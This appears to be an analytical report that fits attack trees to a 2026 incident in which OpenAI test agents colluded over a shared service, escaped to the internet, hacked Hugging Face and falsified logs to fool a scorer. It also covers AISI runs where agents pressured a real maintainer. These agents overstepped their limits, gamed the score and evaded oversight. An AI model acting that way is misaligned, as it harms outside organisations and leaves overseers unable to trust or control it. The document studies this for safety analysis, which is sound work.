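OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another through a service they all used to download software, which they turned into a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

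Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

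The scorer did not read the records. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack was unnecessary even for their own purpose.

The main events were:

- **May:** Agents in training began to leave each other messages through the software service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** Monitoring software raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that it did not need to stop.
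- **5 July:** After the service broke down, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board on the replacement service, and some reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of its systems. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.
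- **19–20 July:** An alert about different activity led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

METR's account has some weaknesses. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but could not rule them out.

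### Where the attack fits on the tree

The root of the example tree, "agents run for 30 days without the developer's knowledge", did not happen. OpenAI knew that the agents were running because it had started them, and it connected them with the attack less than two weeks after the first message on the July board. The leaves were in a mixed state:

| Leaf | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| M: the agent pursues this | No. The agents pursued a better score |
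| R1: it uses the developer's machines | Yes. OpenAI had put the agents there |
| r2a: it has the means to pay or gain access | Yes. Agents gained access to other organisations' machines |
| r2b: it sets itself up there | Partly. Agents ran programs on those machines but were still running at OpenAI themselves |
| O1: automated monitoring misses it | Partly. It raised alerts before and after the attack, but none revealed the attack in progress |
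| O2: human review misses it | Partly. Staff saw the activity in June and let it continue |

If the root were instead "an agent gains access to another organisation's system", the incident would count as a complete success for the attacker. An analyst who had drawn only the tree for G would have had no branch leading to this incident, the best documented of the year.

The alert on 27 June also bears on the gate at O. The agents continued after the alert because it had no effect until a person decided to act on it. If monitoring and review had been independent barriers, the alert alone should have ended the activity. At least on that day, the checks worked in series, which makes O an OR node.

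The agents' choices were far from independent. At most about 4% of the agents that OpenAI had started joined the attack. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew joined it, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. An analyst who tested one agent at a time would have measured a rate near 4%. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the others would learn from them. An analyst building a tree for a single attacker would have no reason to include a step that harms that attacker.

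The software service was a common cause, a single weak point that opened two branches of the attack tree by giving the agents both a way to communicate and a route to the internet. OpenAI now recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

In OpenAI's later experiments, its models' tendency to break into computer systems during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. An analyst should therefore set M for a model in a particular setting. A value measured for a customer's coding assistant could be 100 times too low for the same model in a laboratory test.

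### What earlier models had included

In the attack, isolated agents cooperated and altered records, and their motive was to satisfy a scorer. Loss-of-control models from before July had included some of these features.

The largest gap in the models was cooperation between agents. Barrett and Baum's 2016 tree models how one superintelligent system might escape. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* lists an agent that launches smaller helpers and a network of agents organised in separate cells. It notes that such a network might not be feasible, because groups of agents had tended to break down in earlier tests. Neither technique describes agents with separate tasks that find each other by accident. METR came closer in its May 2026 report, which warned of collusion between AIs, according to the commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

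METR's *Progress Report* had also described the motive, noting how often agents cheated to get through hard tasks. The threat matrix instead assumes an agent whose goals, such as replicating or avoiding shutdown, conflict with its developer's. An analyst who took M from the matrix might have judged it very unlikely and ended the analysis there. Ozer and colleagues did start their model with a forbidden shortcut to a better score, but they wrote the model after the attack.

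METR had counted erasing evidence as one sign of a deceptive agent. The matrix recommends logs that agents cannot change but does not list altering logs as a technique. In July, agents placed false entries in about 7% of the records METR examined. The examples METR found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, though it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR was reading different logs.

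This disagreement matters for the tree because, if an agent can alter the record that both the monitoring software and the reviewers rely on, O1 and O2 share a cause and no longer count as two barriers. Investigators would also have less evidence for correcting the tree afterwards.

### Forecasts with a date

METR judged that in February and March 2026 agents could "plausibly" start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The *Progress Report* specifies that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

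The events of 20 July fit the claim about robustness. Once OpenAI began investigating seriously, it found the link to Hugging Face within about a day. Responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

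The investigation of 5 July fits the example tree less well. It found the administrator access, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating. New agents rebuilt the message board within two days of the tests resuming, although no old agents had survived to help them. According to OpenAI, the model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, and training had rewarded some improvised cooperation. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. An escape can therefore resume through habits learned in training or material left by earlier agents, even if no agent has stayed hidden, and the example tree has no leaf for either route.

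It is harder to say whether METR was right that small rogue deployments were plausible. OpenAI had given these agents permission to run, but not to cooperate or leave their test environment, so the attack is a borderline case under METR's definition. It also involved newer models than those METR had assessed.

The word "plausibly" also makes METR's forecast hard to score, because it doesn't specify a probability. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the attack counts as a rogue deployment and "plausibly" meant 30%, METR's score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, which is worse than saying 50%. If it meant 70%, the score is 0.09. If neither the attack nor anything else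 counts, the two scores are reversed. Without a number, METR's forecast can be read as fitting either outcome.

The ratings in the threat matrix date from April 2026 or earlier. They describe what agents had managed up to then, so a later success does not make them wrong, but it does show how quickly an analyst would have had to replace them:

| Technique | Matrix rating | Description in the matrix | July 2026 |
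|---|---|---|---|
| Evading containment | Partial | No evidence that agents could defeat layered defences | Agents got past several controls and reached the internet |
| Taking over outside computers | Partial | Earlier models had failed at complex attacks with many stages | Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server units |
| Directing many captured machines | Partial | Success near zero | Agents sent instructions to captured machines and collected the results |
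| Evading oversight | Partial | No robust evasion over many steps | Agents altered some records, apparently only as small tests |

Events made the first three descriptions outdated within about three months, which fits the practitioner's warning that the ratings were probably out of date. The attack provides little evidence about the ratings for copying a model out of a company or for replication, because neither would have helped the agents improve their scores.

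All four techniques were rated "partial", so an analyst could learn from the attack only by reading the descriptions. A leaf value with a date, a model and the number of attempts would have been easier to check.

### Fitting a tree after the event

An analyst can now easily draw a tree that leads to the attack on Hugging Face, with leaves for an impossible task, a shared service, exposed credentials and a belief about the scorer. Because the analyst chooses these leaves to match the event, the match is not evidence that the tree will predict anything else.

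Claims about safeguards have the same weakness. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on some of the July records and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the agents had never faced this reviewer. They spent days trying to deceive a scorer they only imagined, and they might have tried to deceive a real reviewer too.

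A fairer check is to apply the fitted tree to an incident its author did not use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one from its own tests. AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. According to the statement Willison quotes, AISI knew of no real-world harm.

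The fitted tree would have predicted the motive correctly, because this agent too was trying to complete a test. It would have been wrong about the rest of the route. The agent in the most serious case did not need a message board or a crowd of other agents. It also tried to deceive a person, which METR had not seen agents attempt when they altered their records. The tree also omitted the barrier that worked, because the maintainer was from neither the developer nor the tester.

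Anthropic found a similar motive when it reviewed incidents involving its own models, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious package in a public software library. It identified two recurring problems: recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which the model disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet.

The second problem suggests a leaf that is missing from the tree for G, "the agent believes that its actions are not real". The leaf's importance is uncertain. Willison also quotes AISI as unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. An agent might attack even if it knew that its target was real, so correcting its beliefs might not stop it.

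AISI's report includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, which most incident reports leave out, so an analyst can use it to estimate a rate for a leaf such as "the agent acts outside its test". This happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The rate applies only to those challenges and that mixture of models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so its own rate may be much higher, but an analyst would need the number of runs for each model to calculate it.
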